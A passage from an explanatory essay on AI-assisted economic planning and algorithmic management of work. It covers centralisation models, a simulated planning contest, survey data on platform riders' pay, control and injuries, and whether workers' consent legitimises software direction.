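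On the scale of five strengths of direction, pricing ranks below assigning and enforcing. But making every employer pay a heavy surcharge to hire members of one church would have much the same effect as banning those people from working. Limiting Max to setting prices is therefore not enough to keep it from directing people. Somebody also has to decide which facts about a person it may attach a price to.

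Parson hopes democratic control can keep Max within bounds. He suggests that a legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set Max's objective function by choosing a few numbers.

- How much weight to give to people who are worse off.
- How much weight to give to the future.
- How far to avoid risk.
- How to weigh material consumption against other things, such as a clean environment.

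This short agenda makes it harder for a firm to lobby for a favour, though Parson worries about the many technical steps between these choices and any actual price. Anyone who could skew those steps even slightly would gain enormous power. None of the four numbers concerns a person's right to refuse a job or keep a fact private, so a society that wanted such rights would have to write them down somewhere else.

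### When central control is more efficient

Parson assumes that the economy can be planned and then asks how. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask when it is efficient to centralise control. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each café has equipment, such as an oven, that either its manager or headquarters can own. Headquarters and both managers can all make an effort that raises the chain's income. For example, a manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

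Contracts can't cover every situation, so the three have to bargain over the income later. A manager's share depends partly on what she could earn without the others, and the share she expects affects how much effort she makes beforehand. The model divides the income using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

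Three parties can join in six orders, and in this model the two managers can't cooperate without headquarters.

1. In three orders, a manager joins before headquarters, so she adds only what she can produce alone.
2. In one order, she joins when headquarters is there but the other manager is not.
3. In two orders, she joins last and completes the business.

Her reward for extra effort is therefore 1/2 of what the effort is worth when she is alone, plus 1/6 of its worth with headquarters only, plus 1/3 of its worth in the full business. The last part is the same whoever owns the ovens, so it does not affect the comparison.

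Let $v$ be the value of a little extra effort when she works with headquarters and one oven. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of this value that she could produce with her own oven and no headquarters. The coordination gain $\lambda$ is the number of times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters can direct both ovens together. If she owns her oven, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is $v/6 + \alpha v/2$. If headquarters owns both ovens, she can produce nothing alone, but the middle term grows to $\lambda v/6$. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

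$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Suppose $v$ is £60 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Owning her oven brings the manager £16, of which £10 comes from working with headquarters and £6 from what she could do alone. Central ownership brings her £10 times $\lambda$, which is more than £16 when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.6. Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the ovens, so above this threshold central ownership always produces more in total. It can also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' effort is valuable enough.

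The result changes if each oven is useless without the local manager's knowledge and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café's oven adds nothing, because nobody present knows how to use it profitably. Under central ownership the manager gets £10, which no longer grows with $\lambda$, but she would get £16 if she owned the oven. Headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is therefore better however large the coordination gain is. This result restates Hayek's argument as a theorem about who should own the tools.

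AI can remove this obstacle by recording what the manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that learn from sales records, sensors and transcripts of skilled people at work. They suggest that analysts at Walmart's headquarters, with data from every till, may now know more about a customer's taste for peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper does. Once headquarters can hold both the knowledge and the ovens, the gain from coordination returns. The table shows the manager's reward for extra effort if $\lambda$ is 2.

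| | She owns the oven | Headquarters owns both ovens |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot pass on her knowledge | £16 | £10 |
| Software has recorded her knowledge | £16 | £20 |

AI can also help headquarters keep track of more branches. In an extended version of the model with ten similar cafés and $\alpha$ still at 0.2, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle only five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

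Some firms centralised their decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. A co-founder said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing grew from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits the model, but chains can also grow for other reasons, including mergers and cheap credit.

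They also expect some decisions to stay local. Software may handle rare situations badly because it has few examples to learn from, and signals take time to reach a distant controller. Laws can require human oversight, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. They think the technical reasons for local control will matter less as AI improves, but laws and preferences could keep decisions local even when central control would produce more.

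### Knowledge that cannot move and knowledge that should not

In the model, knowledge is "inalienable" when its holder cannot hand it over. Philosophers call a right inalienable when its holder may not give it up, even if she wants to. Recording a manager's know-how makes it possible to hand over, but has no bearing on whether she has a right to decide how people use her skills.

The recording also changes her bargaining position. Before, headquarters could produce nothing without her even if it owned every oven, but now it can produce something if she leaves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect workers in this situation to lose bargaining power and have less reason to acquire skills. The chain's income may rise while her share falls, and the condition on $\lambda$ concerns only total income. That condition doesn't settle whether headquarters needed her consent to record her, or whether it should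 pay her each time another café uses what she taught the software.

Even a very large gain in coordination would only show that headquarters should own the ovens. Showing that headquarters may decide how a worker spends each minute of her shift would take a further argument. The size of the loss doesn't determine who has the right to decide, just as it didn't when Ana refused to work nights and pallets were lost.

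### Knowledge created by exchange

The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that no amount of computing power could make socialist planning work, because the knowledge planners need does not exist before people trade. On this view, a record of everything a baker knows would still leave out what she would charge for a lighthouse-shaped wedding cake, because she has never had to think about it. She finds out when a customer asks for one and a rival offers to make it for less. Hayek made a similar point about costs, saying that the lowest cost of making something is exactly what "we want competition to discover", in a passage quoted in *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

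This is a serious objection to Quantity Max and Price Max, which have to work from data that already exist. Parson admits that Max may be unable to observe demand for goods that nobody sells yet. He suggests it could prompt firms to try new products, adjust their prices slightly and watch what happens. That might work for a new flavour of ice cream, but it is harder to see how it would have produced the first telephone. The objection is much weaker against Pigovian Max, under which the baker, her customer and her rival go on bargaining as before.

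It also gives a planner a practical reason to let people refuse. Max can learn something about whether nurses prefer three long shifts to five short ones by offering both and seeing which they take, but very little by assigning the long shifts and seeing that the nurses turn up. However, this reason applies only to refusals that give the planner new information. Once Max could predict with near certainty that a nurse would turn down Sunday work, it would learn almost nothing from letting her do so. Letting her refuse would then need another justification, such as her occupational freedom.

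### A simulated contest between planning and markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares planning with markets in simulated economies, each with 150 industries and 140 firms. The simulation runs each economy in turn under a central planner, a market and a "meta-market" with steadier prices and larger reserves.

The planner relies on input-output accounting, which keeps track of how much each industry uses of the others' products. Suppose making £1 of electricity takes 20p of coal, and making £1 of coal takes 10p of electricity. Final buyers want £100 of electricity and £50 of coal. If $e$ and $c$ are the total amounts that the two industries must produce, then

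$$e = 100 + 0.1c, \qquad c = 50 + 0.2e,$$

which gives about £107 of electricity and £71 of coal. The simulated planner solves the same problem for 150 industries, using estimates of demand that are off by about 3 per cent on average. It also gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms respond to expected profits, and prices rise or fall over ten rounds as goods run short or pile up.

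The program scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution, corruption and violations of rights. It combines the scores into a single loss, using 25 sets of weights. In the five economies reserved for the final test, the average loss was 0.11 for the planner, 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The planner had the lowest loss in every economy under every set of weights. In a simulated fuel shortage, it left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market.

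These results are very weak evidence about real markets, as Fernández Salguero largely accepts. The program assigns firms to industries at random and doesn't let them move. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, while the planner could produce in all 150. The scoring also credits the planner with goods that other industries use up. In the coal example, it would count all £71 of coal as available to final buyers, although power stations had burned £21 of it. None of the figures came from a real economy, and the simulated market had none of the emergency reserves or rationing that governments use in a fuel shortage.

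The simulation is least informative about how planning would treat people. Labour appears in the planner's equations as an amount needed per unit of output, so there are no workers who could turn down a job. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero in advance, so a planner that forced people to work in coal mines would get the same perfect score on rights as one that asked for volunteers. Fernández Salguero proposes that future versions record forced labour, intrusive surveillance and the denial of appeals, and that they treat rights as hard constraints instead of giving them weights in the score.

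The simulation's planner uses some local information, but no region can reject a target or negotiate a different one. So despite its title, the simulation doesn't test polycentric planning, in which regions, towns and industries make many of their own decisions and a central body settles conflicts between them. The program solved the basic equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second, which shows that the arithmetic is easy. The obstacles to planning are therefore getting good data, choosing aims and keeping the planner within limits.

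### Markets that watch their customers

A market, as Hayek described it, can work without anyone collecting much information about the people in it. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without learning who else wanted it or why. *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* treats this privacy as an overlooked advantage of markets, because people who can keep things private are better able to make up their own minds.

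According to the essay, companies such as Amazon, Uber and Facebook have weakened this advantage. They bring buyers and sellers together, but they also record what both groups do and use the records to influence what those groups do next. The traditional argument that markets make people free also depends on people being able to go elsewhere. Milton and Rose Friedman wrote that having other employers to work for protects an employee from coercion by her current one. But each new user makes a platform more attractive to the next, so one company can come to dominate, and people who have built their business or social life on its platform find it hard to leave.

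This is a problem for Pigovian Max, which starts from market prices. If a platform has used a driver's records to work out the lowest fare he will accept, the fare reflects the platform's power over him as well as the value of the ride. Max could tax away the platform's extra profit, but Parson doubts that the usual remedies for market power are enough when people exchange their data for services. He thinks separate rules on who owns and uses data may be necessary.

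Replacing the platforms with a public planner wouldn't remove the problem either. According to the essay, the hardest part of planning without markets is getting people to supply the necessary information without placing them under extreme surveillance. Parson offers a partial solution in which each person has an AI assistant that learns what she wants and passes on only what Max needs. For a nurse, it might pass on that she is available for night shifts at the posted rate, but withhold the lowest rate she would accept. Max would then lose some of its most efficient taxes, because it could not set her pay just above the point at which she would refuse.

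## What do employers' algorithms decide, and what happens to the workers?

Drivers who find work through an app have no assistant like the one Parson imagines to withhold information about them. A driver's phone sends the company his location, how sharply he brakes and how often he turns down rides, and the company also chooses which ride to offer him next. Algorithmic management began with companies like this and has since spread to ordinary employers.

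### Six ways to control work

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on workplace software and found that employers use it to control workers in six ways. They grouped these under three tasks that the economist Richard Edwards described in 1979: directing, evaluating and disciplining workers.

| Task | Function | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | Limits what workers can see or do |
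| Directing | Recommending | Suggests the choice the employer prefers |
| Evaluating | Recording | Collects detailed data on what workers do |
| Evaluating | Rating | Scores workers, often from customers' reviews, or predicts how they will perform |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Removes workers who fall short and finds substitutes |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | Gives workers something, sometimes as part of a game, as soon as they comply |

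Some recommendations are clearly useful. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors by text message. Its software found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency help, and it moved messages containing the word up the queue. The time volunteers took to answer people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39. Reordering the queue probably helped, though other changes may also have contributed.

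Recommendations worked out much worse at a telecommunications company that used software to pick customers for sales staff to approach. The staff earned part of their pay from commission, often disagreed with the software and could not see how it made its choices. They pretended to follow its recommendations, which had in effect become orders, and the company eventually fired many of them.

Restricting what workers can see or do can steer them without an order. For example, a worker can't choose a job she never sees. Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, hid the profile of anyone who had not worked for 30 days. It also sent a warning when a freelancer and a client typed words such as "Skype" or "phone", in case they were planning to deal directly. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small online tasks, let clients rate workers but did not let workers rate clients, so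 workers who had met an abusive client could not use ratings to warn others.

Employers now record work in fine detail because small savings add up. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million. At one large warehouse company, handheld scanners recorded when a worker was late or searched a bin that did not contain the right item. Software turned these records into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low.

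The functions are less separate in practice than in the table. Another company combined ratings from managers, colleagues and clients with data on budgets and deadlines to give each contractor a single score. It used this score both to evaluate contractors and to reward them, giving those with high scores better access to new projects. Upwork used its software's record of failed bids to replace workers, closing the accounts of freelancers who kept bidding without winning any work.

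### One ride, from request to deactivation

A single ride can involve most of these functions. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed studies from the 2010s of ride-hailing companies, mainly Uber and Lyft, and the steps below combine practices those studies documented. Individual apps may have changed since then.

1. **Request.** A passenger asks for a ride. The software compares her location with the live positions of nearby drivers.
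2. **Offer.** The software picks a driver and sends him the request. Uber did not show drivers the destination before they accepted, so they could not easily judge whether a trip was worth taking. A driver could not choose among the waiting passengers himself.
3. **Acceptance.** The driver can decline, but the software records the refusal, along with any trips he cancels, and drivers faced an immediate penalty for rejecting requests.
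4. **Tracking.** During the trip, the phone sends data on his location, speed and braking. A feature called forward dispatch sends him the next request before he has finished the current ride. He can pause it, but it starts again once he logs back in and accepts another ride.
5. **Rating.** The passenger scores him. She does not have to answer for her score as a manager might, and he has few ways to contest it. If she marks him down because of his race, her prejudice enters his average.
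6. **Pay.** The company sets the fare and raises it where demand is high, which it calls surge pricing. The software alerts drivers to places where it expects a surge, but drivers found the surges erratic, so one who crossed town for a higher fare might not get it.
7. **Deactivation.** If his average rating or the share of requests he accepts falls too low, the company can close his account immediately. Only the company can open it again.

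At step 3 the driver seems to have a right to refuse. In an invented example, the company closes the accounts of drivers who accept fewer than 80 per cent of requests. A driver who gets 50 requests in a week can decline ten, but after an eleventh refusal he could lose his income. He also has to choose which requests to decline without knowing where the passengers are going. When Ana had a right to refuse nights, refusing one did not reduce her right to refuse others.

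A minimum rating can be just as strict. If drivers must average at least 4.6 stars out of five, a driver needs nine perfect scores to make up for one one-star score. One angry passenger can therefore cancel out most of a good day's ratings, even over something the company would never have disciplined the driver for.

Food delivery riders describe similar pressure. For *Santé et conditions de vie et de travail des livreurs des plateformes* (2026), Bousmah, Poperl and colleagues interviewed 1,004 riders in Paris and Bordeaux between January and July 2025, nearly all of whom worked for Uber Eats or Deliveroo. About 52 per cent felt they had to accept the trips and hours the app proposed. About 74 per cent followed its instructions for fear of losing access, and about as many felt the company was watching everything they did. Most had not lost their accounts, at least not recently, since they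 were still working, but the company's power to disconnect them still affected what they did, which makes this a case of domination.

The riders' other answers were more mixed. About 63 per cent said the company did not tell them how it assigned orders, but 54 per cent felt free to set their own goals. They split almost evenly on whether the company explained its penalties clearly. When they contacted the company, 49 per cent felt that it listened and understood, and 38 per cent did not. Feeling heard does not mean that the company reversed a decision, though. The European Union's new directive on platform work bans firing by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), but most member states had not written it into national law by late November 2026.

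### How many workers have an algorithm for a boss?

The best European figures come from a survey of workers by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In late 2024 and early 2025, interviewers spoke to 70,316 people across all 27 member states by ringing random mobile numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reports that software allocates the working time of 24 per cent of EU workers. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary on the survey from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says that software also allocates tasks to about one in five. Monitoring is more common, with employers digitally tracking the working hours of 37 per cent.

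Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues put about 2 per cent of workers in a group that faces every form of monitoring and algorithmic management they identified. About 7 per cent are in a "physical" group, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, where software tracks workers' location and directs their work. Another 9 per cent are in an "informational" group, most often in finance and insurance, where software monitors what workers do and evaluates them. A third of workers use digital tools without any monitoring or algorithmic management, and 6 per cent use no digital tools at all.

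The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The figure averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan.

The gap between 79 and 24 per cent arises mostly because the surveys count different things. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any of 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working time. A firm with 1,000 employees that used software to schedule ten of them would count as an adopter, but a survey of its workers would show that software scheduled only 1 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to how many people have their hours set by software. The OECD survey is more useful for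 comparing tools. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms had tools for instructing workers, while 35 per cent had tools for evaluating them. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of firms used software to penalise poor performance and 23 per cent used it to reward good performance.

About 60 per cent of managers thought their own decisions had improved, partly because the tools gave them more information and more freedom to decide. But 28 per cent of those who used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent could not follow the software's logic. A manager who cannot follow the logic can still overrule a roster, but has little basis for deciding whether to. The Swiss officers who placed refugees could also overrule their system, but rarely did.

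People who do professional work remotely through online platforms face much closer control than most employees. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a survey of such workers by Eurofound, an EU research agency, and the European Labour Authority. Three-quarters of respondents said the platform constantly tracked their time, two-thirds said it monitored their communications and half said it watched their screens. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* classes 43 per cent of them as under "comprehensive control", a combination of heavy surveillance, game-like incentives, little choice of tasks and penalties tied to performance.

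### Autonomy and stress

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that workers in their full and physical groups reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility, while those in the informational group showed no significant disadvantage. Software that monitors and scores people is therefore not always associated with worse working conditions.

These are correlations, with at least two possible explanations. Software that directs each movement may leave people less room to decide for themselves than software that reviews their work afterwards. Alternatively, lorry drivers and miners may have had stressful jobs with little discretion before anyone installed the software, and bank staff may find it easier to resist a bad system or leave. A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. A workplace version of the GeoMatch trial could, by introducing the same scheduling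 software at some randomly chosen depots before others and then comparing the staff.

Hilde Nagell's survey of Norwegian workers, summarised by the think tank FEPS, also links algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and lower trust. She found that these consequences were not inevitable and seemed to depend heavily on workplace conditions. Her findings fit the European pattern but have the same limitation, since employers who adopt such software may differ from the rest in other ways.

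Managers told the OECD that the tools had increased their own autonomy, while many workers closely directed by algorithms report having less. Both can be true, because a manager who can use a tool to rearrange twenty people's afternoons in a few seconds has more choices, while those workers have less control over their time.

### Pay and unpaid time

A rider's hourly pay depends on how much of each hour the company pays for. Workers in the United States and a dozen other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders. A rider who earns €10 an hour while delivering but waits 40 per cent of the time averages €6 an hour. The workers' percentages are self-reported, but the French survey gives some idea of how large the effect can be.

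| Average or share, by city | Paris | Bordeaux |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay per order | €5.10 | €3.67 |
| Gross pay per hour | €5.44 | €6.23 |
| Usual working hours a week | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Deliveries in the previous month | 289 | 614 |
| Had at least one accident at work | 69% | 47% |
| Say their health has worsened since they started | 55% | 34% |

Riders in Bordeaux earned less per order than those in Paris but more per hour, because they made more deliveries per hour. Dividing pay per hour by pay per order gives about 1.1 deliveries an hour in Paris and 1.7 in Bordeaux. These figures are rough because the pay per order comes only from riders who shared their app data. Riders in Paris carried the average Uber Eats order 2.6 kilometres, which takes about ten minutes at 15 kilometres an hour. They spent the rest of the hour riding to restaurants, waiting for meals, riding back and waiting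 for the next order. Uber Eats' distance records leave out the riding between one customer and the next restaurant.

Paying riders by the order makes them bear the cost of waiting time, which the company would bear if it paid an hourly wage. When too many riders are online, the idle ones cost the company almost nothing. Software designed for fast deliveries is therefore unlikely to keep riders' waiting times short unless someone adds those times to the objective function.

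After expenses, riders in the two cities kept an average of €880 a month out of €1,480. In the same proportion, their average gross pay of €5.83 an hour becomes about €3.50, which is consistent with Human Rights Watch's statement that they earned less than €4. The software is not the only cause of these low earnings. About 64 per cent of the riders had no residence permit, and nearly three-quarters rented someone else's account, at an average of €528 a month. That money goes to the account's owner, not to Uber Eats or Deliveroo. But riders with their own accounts did not keep much more, averaging €945 a month compared with €840 for those who rented, though they worked fewer hours.

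The sample probably contains more full-time riders than the workforce as a whole, because interviewers found people through support associations and at waiting spots, where riders who work long days are easier to meet. Bousmah and colleagues also checked the hours of 305 Deliveroo riders against data from the app. The riders reported 65.6 hours a week, while the app data showed 57.3. This gap could arise even if riders didn't exaggerate, because they described a usual week while the app data covered one particular month, and anyone who changed accounts during that month would appear to have worked less.

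LVMT (2026), a French transport research laboratory, gives an average working day of 8 hours 35 minutes for riders in Paris, shorter than the ten hours in the other survey. It also found that 78 per cent of riders in Paris and 75 per cent in Lyon worked six or seven days a week. These results appear to come from an October 2025 survey funded by the French road safety authority and reported in *Étude sur les livreurs des plateformes de livraison instantanée* (Vernet, Dablanc and colleagues, 2026). Because the surveys differ, the exact length of the working week is uncertain, but riders in both worked long shifts on most days.

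### Pace and injury

Software can speed up work even when nobody means to hurry the staff. Kellogg and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacy assistants used a robot to store and fetch medicines. The software limited when they could load new stock so that patients waiting for prescriptions came first. This helped patients but made the assistants work harder. An objective function based only on patients' waiting time would omit that extra work and score the change as a pure improvement.

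The warehouse scanner is a more direct case, since a worker who knows that it times each search has a reason to hurry. Finding out whether it also causes injuries would require comparing injury rates in similar warehouses with and without the scanners, or in the same warehouse before and after it began using them, allowing for changes in staff and volume. A high injury rate in a warehouse that uses scanners would not show that they cause injuries, because lifting boxes is risky at any speed.

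The most detailed recent German evidence on delivery riders comes from an online survey by researchers at the Technical University of Dresden for the German Road Safety Council. Anke, Heintzen and colleagues (2026), in *Sicher unterwegs auf zwei Rädern*, analysed answers from 709 riders, who reported an average of 0.91 crashes each over the previous twelve months. At 0.57 injuries per crash, that is about one injury per rider every two years. The rate per hour of work is higher than this suggests, because 63 per cent of the respondents rode only as a side job (Anke, Heintzen and Petzoldt, 2026, *Delivery Riders*).

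Most of these crashes involved no other vehicle. Riders slipped on wet surfaces, caught their wheels in tram tracks or hit uneven ground. Riders who crashed more often tended to be younger, to ride more in bad weather or darkness, to have cycled little as children, and to have grown up outside Germany. The risk was highest in the first months of the job, partly because new riders were more likely to come from abroad and to have little cycling experience.

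According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the Dresden study, new riders have about five crashes in their first year. This may overstate how often they crash, because Anke and colleagues adjust crash rates for time in the job, which can turn a short period into a large annual figure. A rider who crashes once in her first ten weeks has a yearly rate of just over five, but she won't necessarily crash four more times. The extra risk early on seems real, but how long it lasts matters more than the annual figure.

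None of this evidence isolates the effect of the software. The software could affect accidents through deadlines, bonuses or the decision to send riders out on icy evenings, and some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs. But the French figures are evidence against a simple link between pace and accidents. Riders in Bordeaux made more than twice as many deliveries as those in Paris, and far fewer of them had ever had an accident. Heavier traffic in Paris could explain this, as could differences in how long people had been riding.

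The consequences of an accident are clearer than its causes. In the French survey, 78 per cent of riders who had crashed on a bicycle were hurt, and nearly two-thirds of those did not seek medical care. About 97 per cent of all riders said they would get no compensation if health problems stopped them from working. In Germany, 52.5 per cent of riders who had crashed but had not needed long sick leave had not told their employer about the crash. A company that relied on its own accident reports to improve its dispatch software would therefore lack much of the data it needed.

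### Can the same software make work better?

CEPS argues that the problem is what employers choose to optimise. Most systems are designed to cover every shift at low cost, but programmers could also include workers' preferred tasks and colleagues, limits on weekly hours and minimum rest periods. Some fields, including health care, already use software that considers stable schedules and employees' preferences. A program can also track more requests than a supervisor with a spreadsheet, and it can apply the same rule to everyone, including the supervisor's friends.

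This convincingly describes what the software could do, but it doesn't show how employers will use it. Much also depends on whether the software treats a nurse's minimum rest period as a hard constraint or, like Ana's dislike of nights, as a penalty that can be outweighed when the ward is busy enough.

Physical safety is another possible benefit. In Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, researchers behind the Joint Research Centre survey say that recent case studies often found lower physical risks alongside greater psychological ones. A system that tracks a forklift might prevent a collision but still leave the driver feeling watched. The employer has to decide how much tracking safety requires, because location data collected to prevent crashes can also be used to count breaks.

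One laboratory experiment suggests that involving workers could help. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) reports that workers, managers and members of works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) consulted one another about the design of a new technology. They agreed on designs that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve people's jobs, but the experiment did not test whether those designs would work as hoped. Almost two-thirds of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic tools, though there is less to discuss once the firm has bought the software.

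Anke and colleagues suggest a more specific change, adjusting routes and schedules in bad weather. A programmer could stop the software from sending anyone out by bicycle when the roads are icy. This would make riders safer, and those on an hourly wage would lose no pay. Riders paid only by the order would earn nothing, and some of them would probably ask to ride anyway.

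## Does agreeing to the job make the direction legitimate?

A courier who asks to ride on an icy evening knows the roads are slippery and wants the money. He accepted the company's terms when he joined, and he can close the app whenever he likes. On one view, his agreement is enough to make the software's direction legitimate.

*Freedom, domination and the gig economy* (Hickson, 2023) criticises this defence but explains that it appeals because on-demand work seems to remove constraints on when, where and how people sell their labour. Some workers also prefer software to a human boss. Shaf Hussain, a London courier who appears in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), likes having "not got any human boss on me". He says the work offers "zero rights and zero protection", but doubts he could ever work for someone again. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Bad jobs* reports that couriers sometimes rated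 app work above their previous jobs, especially if managers had watched them constantly or colleagues had bullied them.

Angrist and Caldwell report an experiment that put a rough price on such preferences. Taxi drivers often pay a fixed sum to lease a cab or licence and then keep the fares, whereas Uber takes a share of each fare. The experiment offered Uber drivers something like a taxi lease, in which they paid in advance and Uber gave up its share. In an invented example, if a lease cost $100 a week and replaced a 25 per cent fee, a driver would gain once her weekly fares passed $400. Many drivers who would have gained turned the offer down. The results suggest that drivers benefit considerably from being able to work without a lease. They are weaker evidence about ratings or dispatch, because the offer changed only how drivers paid Uber.

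Consent can change what one person may do to another. A surgeon who operates on Ana commits an assault unless she has agreed to it. If agreement can permit surgery, it seems odd that it couldn't permit an instruction to turn left. But Ana's agreement counts only if she knew roughly what the surgeon would do, had some acceptable alternative and could change her mind beforehand. The courier's agreement should meet similar conditions.

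### What drivers know when they sign up

The drivers in *'Don't take a poo!'* joined Uber expecting to provide its better-paid services. Uber's software also sent them UberPool shared rides, which they had never knowingly agreed to provide, and they could face penalties for refusing. Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* describes research by the legal scholar Veena Dubal on drivers who expected a predictable hourly wage but found that their pay changed from minute to minute under rules they could not see.

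Nobody knows everything about a job before taking it. A new nurse can't know which patients she will meet, but she can find out what the hospital pays and what might get her dismissed. Ride-hail drivers may not know even these basic terms. In Lindsey Cameron's *“Making Out” While Driving* (2022), a study of ride-hail work, company guidelines stated that drivers could lose their accounts if their rating fell below a minimum, but did not specify the minimum.

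A driver who still logs on after two years has some idea, from experience, of what she is agreeing to. That is a good answer to complaints about the job in general, but a weaker one to complaints about individual offers. If a hidden rule sets each fare, she can learn what she earns on average, but not why tonight's offer is low or whether she will be offered less work tomorrow if she declines it.

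### Cohen's locked room

Knowing a job's terms does little to make accepting it a free choice if the alternative is hunger. Nozick would still call the choice free unless someone had narrowed the worker's options by violating a right. Cohen's *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) uses a more ordinary test, under which circumstances force a person to do something if she has no reasonable or acceptable alternative. A worker without property may be free to refuse any particular employer but still have to work for one of them.

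Cohen noticed, however, that some British workers with very little money did escape, for example by opening small shops. He imagines ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then close for good behind that person. Each is free to go as long as nobody else tries to leave, but at least nine will have to stay. Cohen concludes that people can be free individually but unfree as a group, because each person's freedom depends on the others not using theirs.

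Ride-hail drivers seem to have more than one option for work. According to *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025), a review of research on platform work, the typical driver stays on a platform for less than six months. This shows that drivers can leave, but not where they go, and some may move to another app with much the same terms.

How much workers depend on the apps varies widely. Kougiannou used 37 interviews to compare food couriers who relied on the apps for all their income with those who rode casually. The dependent couriers had unstable incomes and largely illusory autonomy, while the casual riders benefited from the flexibility. Abernethy (2025), in a thesis on Uber workers in Ontario, discusses the perception of gig work as the "least worst option". A person can rationally choose the least bad option without having an acceptable one.

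Agreement may therefore count fully when a student takes a job to earn holiday money, and much less when a father takes the same job because his rent is due. The company can't cite the father's acceptance as proof that its terms are fair. But it doesn't necessarily wrong him by offering the work, since he would be worse off without the offer.

### What it costs to log off

A driver can leave a platform without giving notice, which most employees can't do. Refusing one instruction while staying on the platform is harder, because the software may count the refusal against her.

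Leaving can also become harder over time. In *Visible hands*, Maffie (2023) used 40 interviews and a survey of 210 ride-hail drivers to study how platforms keep drivers from moving to a competitor. He found that companies use game-like rewards to shield compliant drivers from some of the market's risks, so a driver who moves loses that protection. Cameron and colleagues add that some of the skills drivers learn, such as how to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing, may be useless elsewhere. But 24 of the 63 drivers in Cameron's study worked for at least two platforms. Such drivers could keep several apps open and take whichever ride came first, so no single company had quite the same hold over them.

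Many employers pay more for long service, and a reward for staying isn't automatically a threat. Whether it acts as one depends largely on what the driver would get without it. If the basic terms are decent, losing the bonus is a disappointment, but if drivers can't earn a living without it, the bonus works as a penalty for those who don't get it.

### The games drivers play

People can also come to accept a job by doing it. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked in an American machine shop in the 1970s, where operators paid by the piece played a game they called "making out". They adjusted their effort to beat the production quota, and in trying to win they came to accept rules that management had set. According to *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), early nineteenth-century employers relied heavily on close supervision and the threat of unemployment, while postwar managers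 used more elaborate forms of control and kept coercion in the background.

Cameron looked for workplace games among ride-hail drivers, who rarely meet one another, and found two. Over four years, she conducted 136 interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities. She also drove for 160 hours and took notes on 112 rides as a passenger.

In the relational game, drivers try to give passengers a good experience. One kept blankets, phone chargers and an umbrella in the car, and gave two hungry football fans some sausage. Another compared her talks with upset passengers to a television psychologist's quick cures. These drivers could track their success through the app's ratings. They tended to accept the app's suggestions and saw the company as a partner.

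In the efficiency game, drivers tried to earn as much as possible in the least time. They put a bag on the front seat to discourage conversation, refused to stop at McDonald's and declined rides that looked unprofitable. Many distrusted the app's figures and kept their own accounts. But they could never be sure they were winning, because they didn't know which rides the software had given to other drivers. One was convinced that it sent her out of the city every afternoon just before city fares went up.

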